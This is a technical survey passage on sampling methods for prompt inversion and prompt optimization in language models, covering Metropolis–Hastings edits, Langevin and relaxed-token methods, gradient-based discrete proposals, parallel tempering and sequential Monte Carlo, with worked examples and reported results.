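Whether to accept an edit depends on how much it changes the probabilities of the target completion and the later prompt tokens. The new token's probability given the earlier tokens cancels out, because the proposal draws the token with that same probability. This holds only if the proposal and the prior use the same model at the same temperature.

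Suppose the target completion is "Roger Federer", the current prompt is "who is the best tennis player", and the sampler proposes to replace "best". The figures in this example are invented.

| Token | Probability after "who is the" | Probability of "tennis player" after it | p(y\|x) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best (current) | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.10 | |
| greatest | 0.004 | 0.0015 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
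| president | 0.05 | 0.00000002 | 0.03 | 0.000003 |

For "greatest", r is (0.12/0.10) × (0.0015/0.002), or 0.90. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the edit if the number is below r. If it draws 0.60, the prompt becomes "who is the greatest tennis player".

The new prompt has only 0.18 times the posterior probability of the old one, since "greatest" is a fifth as probable as "best" after "who is the". The sampler still accepts the edit 90% of the time because it proposes "greatest" only a fifth as often as it would propose "best" for the reverse edit, which offsets the lower probability of "greatest".

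With the same random number, the chain rejects "president" and keeps the current prompt. The left-context model proposes "president" more often than "best" because many questions begin "who is the president". Almost none of them continue with "tennis player", so the second factor is 0.00001 and the edit is very unlikely to be accepted.

The likelihood alone can also make an edit unlikely to be accepted. "Worst" fits the later words as well as "best" does, but if it cut the probability of "Roger Federer" from 0.10 to 0.001, r would be 0.01.

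Left-context proposals don't use the words after the edited token, so many edits in the middle of a question clash with those words. This probably helps explain why these chains eventually accept only about one proposal in fifty. An edit to the last token has no later words to clash with, so whether it is accepted depends only on the change in p(y|x).

Insertions and deletions lead to the same formula. Inserting t′ into a prompt of n tokens has probability 0.2 × 1/(n+1) × p(t′|L), and deleting it again has probability 0.2 × 1/(n+1). Because the two kinds of edit are equally likely, everything cancels except the change in p(y|x) and the change in the probability of the later tokens. If the prior includes a marker for the end of the prompt, that marker counts as a later token. Nando Tezoh and colleagues leave this marker out of their prior, so under their formula the probability of accepting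 a token added at the end depends only on p(y|x).

For proposals from the right, the reverse model draws t′ with probability p_rev(t′|R, y), so its suggestions already suit the answer, and words such as "tennis" will come up often for "Roger Federer". If the forward and reverse models described exactly the same joint distribution of questions and answers, the proposal probabilities would again cancel part of the ratio, and r would measure only how well the earlier tokens fit. Nando Tezoh and colleagues trained the two models separately, so the cancellation is inexact and the sampler has to compute the full ratio. Errors in the reverse model can slow the chain down, but the acceptance rule keeps them from changing the chain's target distribution.

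One chain for the output "Roger Federer" ended at "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". The original question asked who has the most Wimbledon singles titles. The sampled prompt is readable, and each phrase follows plausibly from the last, but the whole is clumsy. A series of one- and two-token edits could easily produce a prompt like this.

### Rewriting the whole prompt

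Nando Tezoh and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that treats prompt learning as a sampling problem. But Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Bayes*, had done this a year before for a related kind of prompt, an instruction that a model receives along with every question. Given a small set of questions q₁ … qₙ with correct answers a₁ … aₙ, their target distribution over instructions x is

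p(x|data) ∝ p(x) × p(a₁|q₁, x) × … × p(aₙ|qₙ, x)

A person sets the prior by describing in ordinary language what the prompt should contain. The prior p(x) is the probability that a language model writes x when given this description and asked for a suitable prompt.

Ross and colleagues propose edits with TextGrad, an existing method in which a language model criticises a prompt in words and then revises it. They chose it over random word swaps, which they argue would rarely change an instruction's meaning and would never converge in practice. The revised prompt is the candidate x′, and Q(x′|x) is the probability that the revision process turns x into x′. The standard Metropolis–Hastings rule, which uses both Q(x′|x) and Q(x|x′), determines whether to accept the candidate.

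In practice they approximate most of its terms. They estimate the likelihood from a single training example and raise it to a power β to stand in for the rest of the data. They sample only one chain of reasoning for each likelihood estimate, and when a model's provider withholds probabilities, they use those from an open 70-billion-parameter model. They set β = 100 on two of their three datasets. At that value, a candidate that lowers the probability of the one sampled answer by a tenth multiplies r by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so an unlucky example can eliminate an instruction that is better overall.

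In the tests, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini answered 30 competition math problems (AIME 2024), 100 short factual questions (SimpleQA) and 100 questions about scientific papers (QASPER). Each chain started from a generic instruction to think step by step and ran for 60 steps, or 20 on QASPER. Ross and colleagues took ten prompts spaced along each chain and drew one answer from each. They compared these ten answers with ten from the starting prompt and ten from the final prompt of an ordinary TextGrad run of the same length.

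Calibration error in the table is the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy, where confidence is the share of the ten answers that agree. All figures are percentages.

| | AIME accuracy | SimpleQA accuracy | QASPER accuracy | AIME calibration error | SimpleQA calibration error | QASPER calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 9.0 | 47.8 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 18.0 | 26.2 |
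| TextGrad | 11.9 | 46.6 | 58.8 | 27.4 | 17.7 | 21.6 |
| Textual Bayes | 15.0 | 48.6 | 60.9 | 22.0 | 15.4 | 17.7 |

The standard errors are between 0.5 and 1.6 points, so the gain in accuracy over the starting prompt is within the noise on SimpleQA but clear on the other two. Two simpler methods, which reword the question or vary the system message, were slightly better calibrated on AIME (21.1% and 19.7%) but less accurate (12.6% and 7.2%).

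One SimpleQA question was about the population of Lesbury, Northumberland, in 2011, which was 1,007. TextGrad's prompt produced 1,154 in seven of ten answers, while the sampled prompts produced it in four and gave six other figures in the rest. Both methods were wrong, but the wider spread of answers from the sampled prompts better indicated that the model's answer was unreliable.

Textual Bayes differs from TextGrad in two ways that the comparison does not separate. It can reject a bad revision, and it draws its answers from ten prompts instead of one. Ross and colleagues credit the rejection step and describe their sampler as effectively performing "stochastic prompt optimization". The results are good evidence that a varied set of decent instructions is useful, but much weaker evidence that the set represents the posterior, because the chains were short and the likelihood estimates were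 rough.

### Small edits and whole rewrites

A chain that edits one token at a time has trouble moving from one good prompt to another when every prompt in between is bad. Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, give the example of turning "How are you?" into "How art thou?" one word at a time. The chain has to pass through "How art you?", which it will probably reject as ungrammatical. A question about tennis champions and "Which Swiss sportsman was born in Basel in 1981?" both lead to Roger Federer, but a chain at the first might never reach the second, because the prompts between them would be half about tennis and half about birthplaces.

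Forristal and colleagues compared the two kinds of move by sampling LLaMA-7B's paraphrases of one 13-token sentence, a distribution from which they could also draw exact samples. They ran 100 chains of ten steps in which another language model, Flan-T5-XXL, rewrote the whole sentence, and 100 chains of 130 steps that changed one token at a time. The average energy of the sentences from the whole-sentence chains was closer to that of 1,000 exact samples, although these chains evaluated LLaMA-7B only a thirteenth as often.

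Matching the average energy for one sentence is a limited test, and Forristal and colleagues had also changed the acceptance rule. Flan-T5-XXL often returned a sentence unchanged, which slowed the chain. To speed it up, they replaced Q(x|x′), the probability of undoing the rewrite, with the probability of leaving the old sentence unchanged. They acknowledge that the usual guarantee then no longer strictly applies. The experiment therefore supports rewriting as a fast way to move the chain, but is weaker evidence that it produces sentences with the right frequencies.

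The main difficulty with this kind of proposal is that the exact rule needs the probability that the rewriter would turn the new prompt back into the old one, word for word, whereas both Q terms for a token edit come directly from the model's next-token probabilities. A rewriter that is good at improving prompts will hardly ever reverse a rewrite exactly, so the rule rejects many of its improvements unless the likelihood rises enough to compensate.

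Some samplers omit the correction. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) have a language model rewrite practice problems for another model to learn from. They write down the exact correction but omit it because it is intractable, and they warn that running the chain longer would not make the sampling exact. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), a language model revises hypotheses written in words, and the acceptance rule uses only the likelihood ratio.

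Omitting the correction can greatly distort the samples. Suppose two prompts have the same prior and likelihood, and the rewriter turns the first into the second 20% of the time but the second into the first only 0.2% of the time. Without the correction, the chain accepts every move between them and spends a hundred times as long at the second prompt, although the posterior gives them equal probability.

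Moves can also be intermediate in size. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which samples a model's answers, picks a random position and redraws everything after it. If we applied this to fixed-length prompts and redrew the tokens from the prior, no old tokens would remain to the right of the edit, and r would reduce to p(y|x′)/p(y|x). But redrawing from an early position gives an almost fresh prompt from the prior, and few of those produce y. Zhou and Ou instead use gradients to choose better single-token edits, because changing many tokens at once makes the energy jump and the acceptance rate fall.

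A chain can also combine several kinds of move. Choosing among them at random preserves the posterior if each kind preserves it and the choice does not depend on the current prompt. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) uses this argument for a sampler in which one chain explores and another can jump to a high-probability region that the first has found.

For prompt inversion, the reverse model could supply such jumps. It writes a question from y alone, without reference to the current prompt, so Q(x′|x) is p_rev(x′|y) and Q(x|x′) is p_rev(x|y), both of which the model can compute exactly. Nando Tezoh and colleagues use the reverse model only to start the chain and to propose single edits, but an occasional fresh question from it could move the chain from tennis to Basel in one step, and the correction would still apply. The jumps would be accepted often enough only if the reverse model's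 questions already resembled draws from the posterior.

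## Sampling with noisy gradient steps

Left-context proposals ignore the target completion, and the chain rejects most of them. The energy's gradient can guide the chain better. Because the target model computes the energy with smooth functions, one backward pass yields this gradient, which shows how small changes at every position in the prompt would raise or lower the energy. Langevin dynamics is a form of MCMC whose moves are based on this gradient.

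### Downhill steps plus noise

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, which in GPT-2 is a vector of about a thousand numbers. Let e stand for the embeddings of all the tokens in a prompt. A Langevin step changes them to

e′ = e − (α/2) × ∇U(e) + √α × ξ

Here ∇U(e) is the gradient of the energy, α is the step size, and ξ is a vector of independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The gradient term moves the prompt toward lower energy, and the noise term moves it in a random direction. The unknown constant p(y) is the same for every prompt, so its gradient is zero and the sampler can run without computing it.

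Without the noise, this is ordinary gradient descent. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that descent alone may get stuck in a local minimum and fail to explore other plausible regions.

The noise has to be the right size for the step. Suppose x is a single number with energy x²/2, so that the target distribution is a bell curve with variance 1. The gradient is x, and the update becomes

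x′ = (1 − α/2) × x + √α × ξ

Each step multiplies the variance by (1 − α/2)² and then adds α. The variance settles at 1/(1 − α/4), which is 1.03 for α = 0.1 and 1.33 for α = 1, so small steps sample almost correctly. With no noise, the variance shrinks to zero and every path ends at the minimum. Doubling the variance of the noise doubles the variance of the samples, which amounts to sampling at temperature 2. At temperature T, the target distribution is proportional to exp(−U/T), so prompts become more equally likely as T rises.

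An acceptance step would remove the remaining error, but Langevin samplers for text usually omit it. Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023) note in *Structured Voronoi Sampling* that the uncorrected method still converges when the energy is smooth, but isn't guaranteed to when the energy has jumps. Text causes this difficulty because token embeddings are isolated points. A small step away from the embedding of "best" lands on a vector that belongs to no token, so the model can compute an energy there even though the vector can't be typed as part of a prompt.

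### Relaxing the tokens

The sampler can get around the obstacle by moving through the space between tokens and converting the result to text afterwards. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022) did this for text generation in general in *COLD Decoding*. They gave each position a score for every token in the vocabulary and fed the model the corresponding blend of embeddings, much as in Denamganaï and Subr's search. The scores can take any value, so Langevin steps can adjust them gradually.

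COLD's energy is a sum of several terms. One rewards fluency by comparing the proportions at each position with the model's prediction from the blended tokens before it. Another rewards blends that make a fixed later text probable. In "The ___ has eight legs", this second term pushes the blank towards words that "has eight legs" could follow. If we call the blank x and the later text y, the second term is log p(y|x), and the fluency term acts roughly as the prior.

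After 2,000 steps, the method turns the scores into text from left to right. At each position the language model lists its most probable next tokens, and the method picks the one with the highest score. This keeps the text readable, but the language model influences the wording a second time, after the sampling is over.

Qin and colleagues tested COLD on a task close to prompt inversion. Given the first and last sentences of a short story, GPT-2 XL had to write the middle. People rated 200 examples on a five-point scale for how well the new sentence led into the ending. COLD scored 3.06, an earlier gradient method 2.83, and a model that never saw the ending 2.68. Ratings for overall coherence were closer together, at 2.96, 2.87 and 2.70.

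These ratings show that COLD finds suitable text, but not that it finds it with the right frequencies. This experiment used a step size of 0.1 in a formula without the factor of one half, so sampling requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45. COLD's usual schedule starts the noise at 1 and lowers it in stages to 0.01, which Qin and colleagues describe as a transition from exploration to optimization. By the end, the noise is far too weak for sampling, and the method is close to plain gradient descent.

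### FluentPrompt

In *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) applied Langevin steps directly to the embeddings. After each step, they replaced every vector with the embedding of the nearest token, an operation called projection. In their early experiments without projection, most low-energy solutions were garbled text. Working with embeddings takes much less memory than keeping a score for every vocabulary token at every position.

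Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, used this scheme to look for prompts. Their method, FluentPrompt, puts 5 or 10 adjustable tokens in front of an input such as a film review. It looks for tokens that make GPT-2 Large continue "It was" with the correct label, "positive" or "negative". The update is

e′ = projection of [e − η × ∇U(e) + √(2ηβ) × ξ]

and the energy is a weighted sum of −log p(label | prompt, input) and −log p(prompt). In the main comparison, fluency had a weight of only 0.003 or 0.01, with the rest on the task.

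The factor β acts as a temperature, which FluentPrompt lowers from 1 to 0.0001 over the run. For an unprojected chain with small steps, raising a prompt's energy by 1 makes it 2.7 times less probable at β = 1, but about 22,000 times less probable at β = 0.1. Each run therefore begins by roughly sampling prompts and ends by searching for low-energy ones. Some of the variety in FluentPrompt's results comes from repeating the run with ten random seeds and several step sizes.

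Shi and colleagues compared 40 ten-token prompts per task with 40 from a baseline that took the same projected gradient steps, but without noise or a fluency term. Two tasks were to classify film reviews (SST-2) and Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and the third was to identify the topic of a news story (AG News).

| Task | Method | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
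| Film reviews | Baseline | 84.99% | 90.48% | 13.89 |
| Film reviews | FluentPrompt | 87.54% | 90.14% | 9.27 |
| Amazon reviews | Baseline | 83.36% | 86.95% | 13.33 |
| Amazon reviews | FluentPrompt | 85.20% | 88.20% | 10.20 |
| News topics | Baseline | 69.74% | 80.50% | 15.68 |
| News topics | FluentPrompt | 73.34% | 79.50% | 10.93 |

FluentPrompt raised average accuracy on every task and made the prompts much more probable, though they were still far from normal writing. A log perplexity of 9.27 means a perplexity of about 11,000 if the logarithms are natural. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the fluency term.

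The best five-token prompts were easier to read. One for film reviews, 'Kubrick, "The Shining', had an accuracy of 87.5% and a perplexity of 13.1. The baseline's garbled example had a similar accuracy, 87.6%, but a perplexity above a million. GPT-2 with no prompt reached 66.5% accuracy.

Good prompts tended to mention the subject of the task, and some contained negative words such as "disappointing". Shi and colleagues suggest that these words offset the model's bias towards answering "positive". Across all the prompts, those that balanced the possible labels more evenly tended to give higher accuracy, with rank correlations between roughly 0.4 and 0.8.

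None of the prompts stated the task or gave an instruction. Shi and colleagues suggest that this may be because GPT-2 Large was not trained to follow instructions. Low perplexity made the best prompts readable, but they were still unlike what a person would write to get a review classified.

Researchers have also used relaxed-token sampling in red-teaming, where testers look for prompts that make a model misbehave.

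### How projection biases the sample

With projection, the chain no longer visits prompts in proportion to their posterior probability. Suppose there are only two tokens, with embeddings at −1 and +1 on a line, and the energy at +1 is higher by 3. The token at −1 should then appear about 20 times as often as the other. Suppose also that the energy curve is flat at both points and rises only between them. The gradient is zero at each token, so the chain moves by noise alone and is equally likely to cross the midpoint from either token. It therefore spends half its time at each, although the posterior probability of the token at −1 is about 95%.

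The chain goes wrong because it uses only gradients at the tokens, which don't determine the tokens' energies. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) make this argument against Kumar and colleagues' method in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, and it applies equally to FluentPrompt.

Reducing the step size, which usually reduces errors in Langevin dynamics, makes sampling worse here. With α = 0.01, the noise in the two-token example has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the midpoint is a distance of 1 away, so the chain would need a ten-standard-deviation push to cross it. After any smaller push, projection returns the chain to the token it started from, so in practice it never moves.

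COLD's error comes instead from sampling a distribution over all possible scores, most of which lie between tokens. If two tokens have the same energy but one has twice as much equally low-energy space around it, a perfect sampler over that space would return the token with more space twice as often. The formula for this relaxed distribution looks like the posterior, but it adds up a token's probability over the region around it, whereas the posterior assigns probability to the token itself.

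Du and colleagues checked both methods on a toy language model with a two-token vocabulary, small enough to calculate the target distribution exactly. COLD's long-run distribution was far from the target. The projection method's was wrong at every step size but fairly close at some, which may explain why the method tends to work better than COLD in practice.

An acceptance rule could in principle correct the projected chain, but applying it requires the probability of proposing each token, which is the probability that the noise lands anywhere in the region closest to that token. Computing this means evaluating an integral in about a thousand dimensions, and the approximate methods that Du and colleagues tried barely worked in a hundred. Amini and colleagues had built a sampler around these regions and made it practical by assuming that they all have the same volume. Du and colleagues, who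 include all three of the sampler's creators, later called this assumption unrealistic for real language models.

### Proposals that stay on tokens

The other way round the obstacle is to use the gradient only to choose among actual tokens. Instead of adding noise and projecting, the sampler calculates how probable the Langevin step would be to land exactly on each token's embedding, and then rescales these values so that they add up to one. After some algebra, the proposal is

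Q(e′|e) ∝ exp(−½ × ∇U(e)·(e′ − e) − ‖e′ − e‖² / (2α))

*A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022) introduced this scheme. The product ∇U(e)·(e′ − e) is a linear estimate of the change in energy, and the second term penalises tokens far from the current one, where that estimate is unreliable. The formula splits into a separate softmax for each position, so one gradient is enough to propose new tokens throughout the prompt.

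Suppose the prompt is "who is the best tennis player" and the sampler is choosing a replacement for "best" from three candidates, with α = 4. The figures are invented.

| Candidate | Predicted energy change | Squared distance | Exponent | Share of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | −1 | 4 | 0 | 74% |
| worst | +2 | 4 | −1.5 | 16% |
| Swiss | −6 | 40 | −2 | 10% |

The gradient strongly favours "Swiss", which would suit the answer "Roger Federer". Without the distance term, "Swiss" would get 91% of the proposals. The distance term reduces that share to 10% because the embedding of "Swiss" is far from that of "best", and the predicted drop may not be real at that distance.

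Because the proposal is a softmax over tokens, the Metropolis–Hastings correction is now practical. The sampler computes the actual energy of the new prompt and the gradient there, which gives the probability of proposing the old token again. The factor of ½ helps keep the acceptance rate up. If the predictions were exact, a move that lowered the energy by 2 would be e times as probable as under the distance term alone, and the reverse move would be 1/e times as probable. The ratio of these two factors is e², which cancels the posterior ratio in the acceptance rule, apart from the normalising constants of the two softmaxes.

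Du and colleagues adapted the scheme to GPT-2. They found that the squared distance gave low acceptance rates because a few coordinates with large differences dominated it, so they replaced it with other measures of distance. Their first sampler proposes changes at all positions at once. It works well from a random start, but once sentences begin to form, it proposes at most one change at a time, and about 15% of its proposals change nothing. They therefore added a second sampler, Gibbs-with-Langevin, which takes one position at a time and always proposes a different token.

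They also considered leaving out the correction. For energies that are quadratic functions of the embeddings, the uncorrected chain's error disappears as the step size goes to zero. But they proved that its mixing time grows exponentially as the step shrinks, so very small steps are impractical.

Du and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 itself by comparing each chain's energy with the average energy of 2,000 exact samples, which were texts the model generated normally. Both of their samplers soon reached that average, while the projection method's energy fell at first but never settled there. Matching the average energy is only a partial check, since a chain stuck among one kind of text could also match it.

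They then asked for restaurant reviews about a given type of food. Using the two samplers in turn produced the right type in 99% of cases, with a perplexity of 5.2, close to that of GPT-2's unconstrained reviews. The projection method produced the right type in 58% of cases, with a perplexity of 33. This is good evidence that staying on tokens is useful in practice, but only the toy model and the energy test give evidence on whether the samples are correct.

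In *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, Pynadath and Zhang (2025) also blame continuous sampling for poor text, because it changes a sequence only in small increments. Qin and colleagues had argued the opposite, because a sampler that edited tokens stayed near its starting text while COLD explored more widely. That sampler did not use gradients, so the two findings are compatible. Gradients seem to help, and it's better to apply them to real tokens.

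Some recent methods use the proposal without the rest of the sampler. Pynadath and Zhang use it to pick a sequence of guide tokens. The model then writes a new response, choosing at each position the token with the highest score after a penalty for distance from the guide. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin, 2026) keeps only the gradient term and uses it to suggest tokens during decoding. Both methods represent each token as a separate axis instead of an embedding. This makes all other tokens equally far from the current one, so dropping the distance term loses little information about which to choose. These methods steer text usefully, but without the correction they aren't guaranteed to sample from the intended distribution.

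### One position at a time

Zhou and Ou brought the corrected sampler to prompts in BayesPO (July 2026). With K example inputs qᵢ and outputs yᵢ, the energy of an instruction x is

U(x) = −log p(x) − log p(y₁|x, q₁) − … − log p(yₖ|x, qₖ)

In each round, the sampler visits the prompt's positions in random order. At each position, it computes the gradient, draws a different token from the softmax, and applies the acceptance rule. If it accepts the token, it computes the next position's gradient with the new token in place.

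GPT-2 uses the same embedding for a token as an input and as a prediction target, but the Qwen2.5 models in these experiments have separate input and output embeddings. The likelihood depends on a prompt token only as an input, while the prior also depends on it as a prediction target. For Qwen2.5, Zhou and Ou therefore compute a gradient for each role and add the two predicted energy changes. They measure distance with the input embeddings.

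A first test gave the sampler four examples of English phrases translated into classical Chinese and started it from random text. The best of ten runs on a 0.5-billion-parameter model found a Chinese prompt meaning "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression." With four pairs of antonyms, the best run found a request to generate a negative statement, which is related to the task but doesn't quite describe it.

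The prompt length is fixed, usually at 20 tokens in the larger tests, and the prior has no term for the end of the prompt. The prior therefore doesn't penalize a prompt for stopping mid-sentence, as many of BayesPO's results do.

### Hot and cold chains

Single-token edits still have trouble getting past bad prompts, because a gradient describes only a prompt's immediate surroundings. Suppose every route to a better prompt passes through a prompt whose energy is 10 higher than the current one's. With symmetric proposals, a chain at temperature 1 accepts the move to that prompt about once in 22,000 tries. At temperature 2 it accepts the move about once in 148 tries, but its samples come from the wrong distribution.

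Parallel tempering runs several chains at different temperatures and lets them exchange prompts. Only the chain at temperature 1 samples from the posterior. From time to time, the method picks two chains, i and j, with neighbouring temperatures and swaps their prompts with probability

min(1, exp[(1/Tᵢ − 1/Tⱼ) × (U(xᵢ) − U(xⱼ))])

If the chain at temperature 1 has a prompt with energy 50 and the chain at temperature 2 has one with energy 46, they always swap prompts. If the energies are reversed, so that the colder chain has the better prompt, they swap with probability exp(−2), or about 14%. These unfavourable swaps are needed to keep each chain's long-run distribution correct.

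With only two chains, swaps may be very rare, because the hot chain spends most of its time at prompts that the cold chain would almost never visit. If the chains have energies of 50 at temperature 1 and 80 at temperature 2, the probability of a swap is about one in three million. With energies of 50 at temperature 1 and 53 at temperature 1.06, it is 84%. Adding chains at intermediate temperatures can therefore let a good prompt move from the hot chain to the cold one in stages.

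*Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* (Liang, Jia and Zhou, 2025) combines tempering with the same kind of gradient proposal. It shows, under a simplifying assumption, that states move between the hottest and coldest chains most efficiently when all neighbouring pairs swap equally often. Chains rarely swap if their temperatures are too far apart, but they add little variety when the temperatures are too close.

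Zhou and Ou tested tempering on Li Bai's poem "Quiet Night Thought", using a 7-billion-parameter model. The text began with "Below are two lines from Quiet Night Thought:" and ended with the poem's fourth line, "I lower my head and think of home." The sampler had to fill the six-token gap between them. It started from the model's own guess, which was the poem's first line, about moonlight before the bed. The third line, in which the speaker looks up at the moon, has lower energy because it leads into the fourth.

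A single chain never left the first line. Nine chains, at temperatures from 1 to 2, found the third line within 4,000 rounds, and prompts often moved between temperatures. This is a small inversion problem, with the fourth line as y and the missing line as x. The test used only one poem, and the nine chains did about nine times as much computation as the single chain. Nine independent chains at temperature 1 would have been a fairer comparison, although most of them would probably have got stuck too if they had all started from the same line.

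### Results on 24 tasks

The main test used 24 simple tasks, such as making a word plural or translating it into Spanish. For each task, APE, an existing method, used a language model to propose possible instructions from examples. BayesPO then started eight chains from APE's best prompt and ran them for 1,000 rounds, with six examples in the energy function.

Average accuracy on unseen questions rose from 60.04% to 63.23%. Accuracy rose on 13 tasks, fell on nine and stayed the same on two. The "Second Letter" task, where accuracy rose from 10% to 63%, accounts for 2.2 of the 3.2 points. The average gain on the other 23 tasks was about one point.

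| Task | Energy before | Energy after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Letter | 178.19 | 91.04 | 10% | 63% |
| Word in Context | 236.09 | 129.09 | 8% | 34% |
| Membership | 324.07 | 147.27 | 81% | 49% |
| Starting With | 190.53 | 141.22 | 33% | 14% |
| Difference | 85.57 | 72.44 | 100% | 100% |
| Passivization | 109.56 | 66.18 | 100% | 100% |

APE's prompt for "Second Letter" asked for the second letter of a word, but then said the writer really wanted the second-to-last one. BayesPO's version restored the emphasis on the second letter. BayesPO seems most useful when, as here, the starting prompt is nearly right but contains a damaging phrase.

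In "Membership", the model must pick out the animals from a list of words. Its energy fell the most of the six tasks, but its accuracy dropped from 81% to 49%. The new prompt mentioned "4-5 characters", which probably suited the six examples but not the task as a whole. In "Starting With", the general phrase "input sentence" became "selected SMS", and accuracy also fell. Zhou and Ou interpret both drops as overfitting to a very small set of examples.

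On translation into French, APE's prompt had the source and target languages the wrong way round. BayesPO corrected them, but accuracy still fell from 49% to 40%.

These scores are for the lowest-energy prompt that the chain at temperature 1 encountered, so BayesPO uses a sampler as an optimiser. This is common. Pynadath and Zhang also keep the sample that best satisfies their constraint, and Qin and colleagues choose one output from several. Selecting the best sample makes sense for someone who needs a single working instruction, but it means we can learn little from the scores about how accurate typical prompts from the posterior are.

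Choosing the lowest-energy prompt may also make the overfitting worse. With six examples, many instructions fit about equally well, and the one with the lowest energy is likely to fit quirks of those examples. Prompts drawn at regular intervals from the chain at temperature 1 might share the general idea without all sharing the same quirk. The same run already produces these prompts, so testing this would only require keeping them and measuring their accuracy too.

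## Building prompts left to right with weighted candidates

The chains in the last two sections start from a complete prompt and change it. A sampler can also write a prompt from first token to last, as a language model does, if it has a way to favour beginnings that will lead to y. Sequential Monte Carlo, an extension of importance sampling, writes many prompts at once and repeatedly shifts computation to the promising ones.

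### Weighting whole prompts

Importance sampling draws complete prompts from a proposal q(x) that is easy to sample, and gives each one a weight:

w(x) = p(x) × p(y|x) / q(x)

It then picks one of the prompts with probability proportional to its weight. With enough draws, the pick is very nearly a posterior sample. If the proposal is the prior, p(x) and q(x) cancel, and the weight is the likelihood.

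In the "Paris" example, a hundred draws from the prior would on average contain the capital question 60 times, the Louvre question 39 times and the garbled string once. Each draw of these prompts has a weight of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.95 respectively, so the weights of all hundred draws add up to 38.75. The capital question accounts for 30 of that total, or 77%, which is its posterior probability. The average weight, 0.3875, is p(y), so importance sampling also estimates the constant that MCMC avoids computing.

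The method works here because the prior already resembles the posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions importance sampling needs about exp(D) draws, where D is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the proposal. With the prior as proposal, D is the average of log [p(y|x) / p(y)] over posterior samples. Suppose y has a probability of 10⁻⁵ after each suitable prompt, but only 10⁻¹⁵ after a prompt drawn at random from the prior. The sampler then needs about 10¹⁰ draws. With far fewer, it will probably never draw a suitable prompt, and it will pick the least bad of the unsuitable ones.

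A better proposal reduces D. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes one for a single-token target. It starts from an independent distribution over tokens at each input position and uses the model's gradients to favour tokens that should raise the target's score. The paper uses the weighted inputs to estimate p(y), but they would also serve as approximate posterior samples. However, a prior with independent tokens is much simpler than a language model and doesn't account for fluency.

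Importance sampling also wastes computation on prompts that went wrong early. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that the weights make their correction only once a sequence is complete, although it is often clear much sooner that the sequence cannot succeed.

### Growing many prompts together

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps a set of K partial prompts, called particles, and repeats three operations, which *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls extend, reweight and resample. It adds one token to every particle, then multiplies each particle's weight by a factor that depends on the new token. If a few particles have most of the weight, it draws K new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, then sets all the weights equal. Resampling may copy a high-weight particle several times and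 usually removes low-weight ones.

To decide when to resample, the sampler computes the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / (W₁² + W₂² + … + W_K²)

where the Ws are the particles' shares of the total weight. If four particles have equal shares, the ESS is 4. If one of them has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1. A typical rule is to resample when the ESS falls below half of K.

SMC needs a score for unfinished prompts, but in prompt inversion the likelihood of the output can be computed only once the prompt is complete. If the sampler draws each token xₜ from the prior and scores the first t tokens, sₜ, by their prior probability, the weight factor at every step before the last is p(xₜ|sₜ₋₁) / p(xₜ|sₜ₋₁), which is 1. All particles therefore have equal weight until the final token, when their weights become the likelihoods. SMC then reduces to importance sampling and needs the same 10¹⁰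 draws. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) makes the same point about language models that fill in masked tokens in several passes.

The score of a partial prompt has to account for the tokens still to come, so it can't just be the probability that y comes next. "Paris" is a very unlikely continuation of "What is the capital of", even though the prompt is one word away from a question that produces "Paris" half the time.

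### Twist functions

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to provide this score. The twist function ψₜ(sₜ) is a learned estimate of how likely a partial prompt is to end up producing y. They use it to define a target distribution for each length. Applied to prompts, it is

πₜ(sₜ) = p(sₜ) × ψₜ(sₜ) / Zₜ

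where Zₜ is a constant that the sampler does not need. At the last token, the true likelihood p(y|x) replaces the twist, so the final target πₙ is the posterior. The factor that multiplies a particle's weight at step t is

wₜ = [p(xₜ|sₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ|sₜ₋₁)] × [ψₜ(sₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(sₜ₋₁)]

The first ratio corrects for the proposal, as in importance sampling, and is 1 if the tokens come from the prior. The second compares how likely the particle is to lead to the given output after the new token with how likely it was before.

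The product of these factors over a whole prompt is the importance weight, p(x) × p(y|x) / q(x), because every twist appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator and cancels. With enough particles, the samples therefore come from the posterior even if a twist is bad, but a bad twist can make the sampler drop good beginnings and need many more particles.

The best twist follows from the final target. For the finished prompts to follow the posterior, their beginnings must too. The posterior probability of a beginning is the sum of p(x) × p(y|x) over all prompts that start with it, divided by p(y). Taking p(sₜ) outside the sum leaves

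ψₜ*(sₜ) = Σ p(rest|sₜ) × p(y|sₜ, rest), summed over every way to finish the prompt

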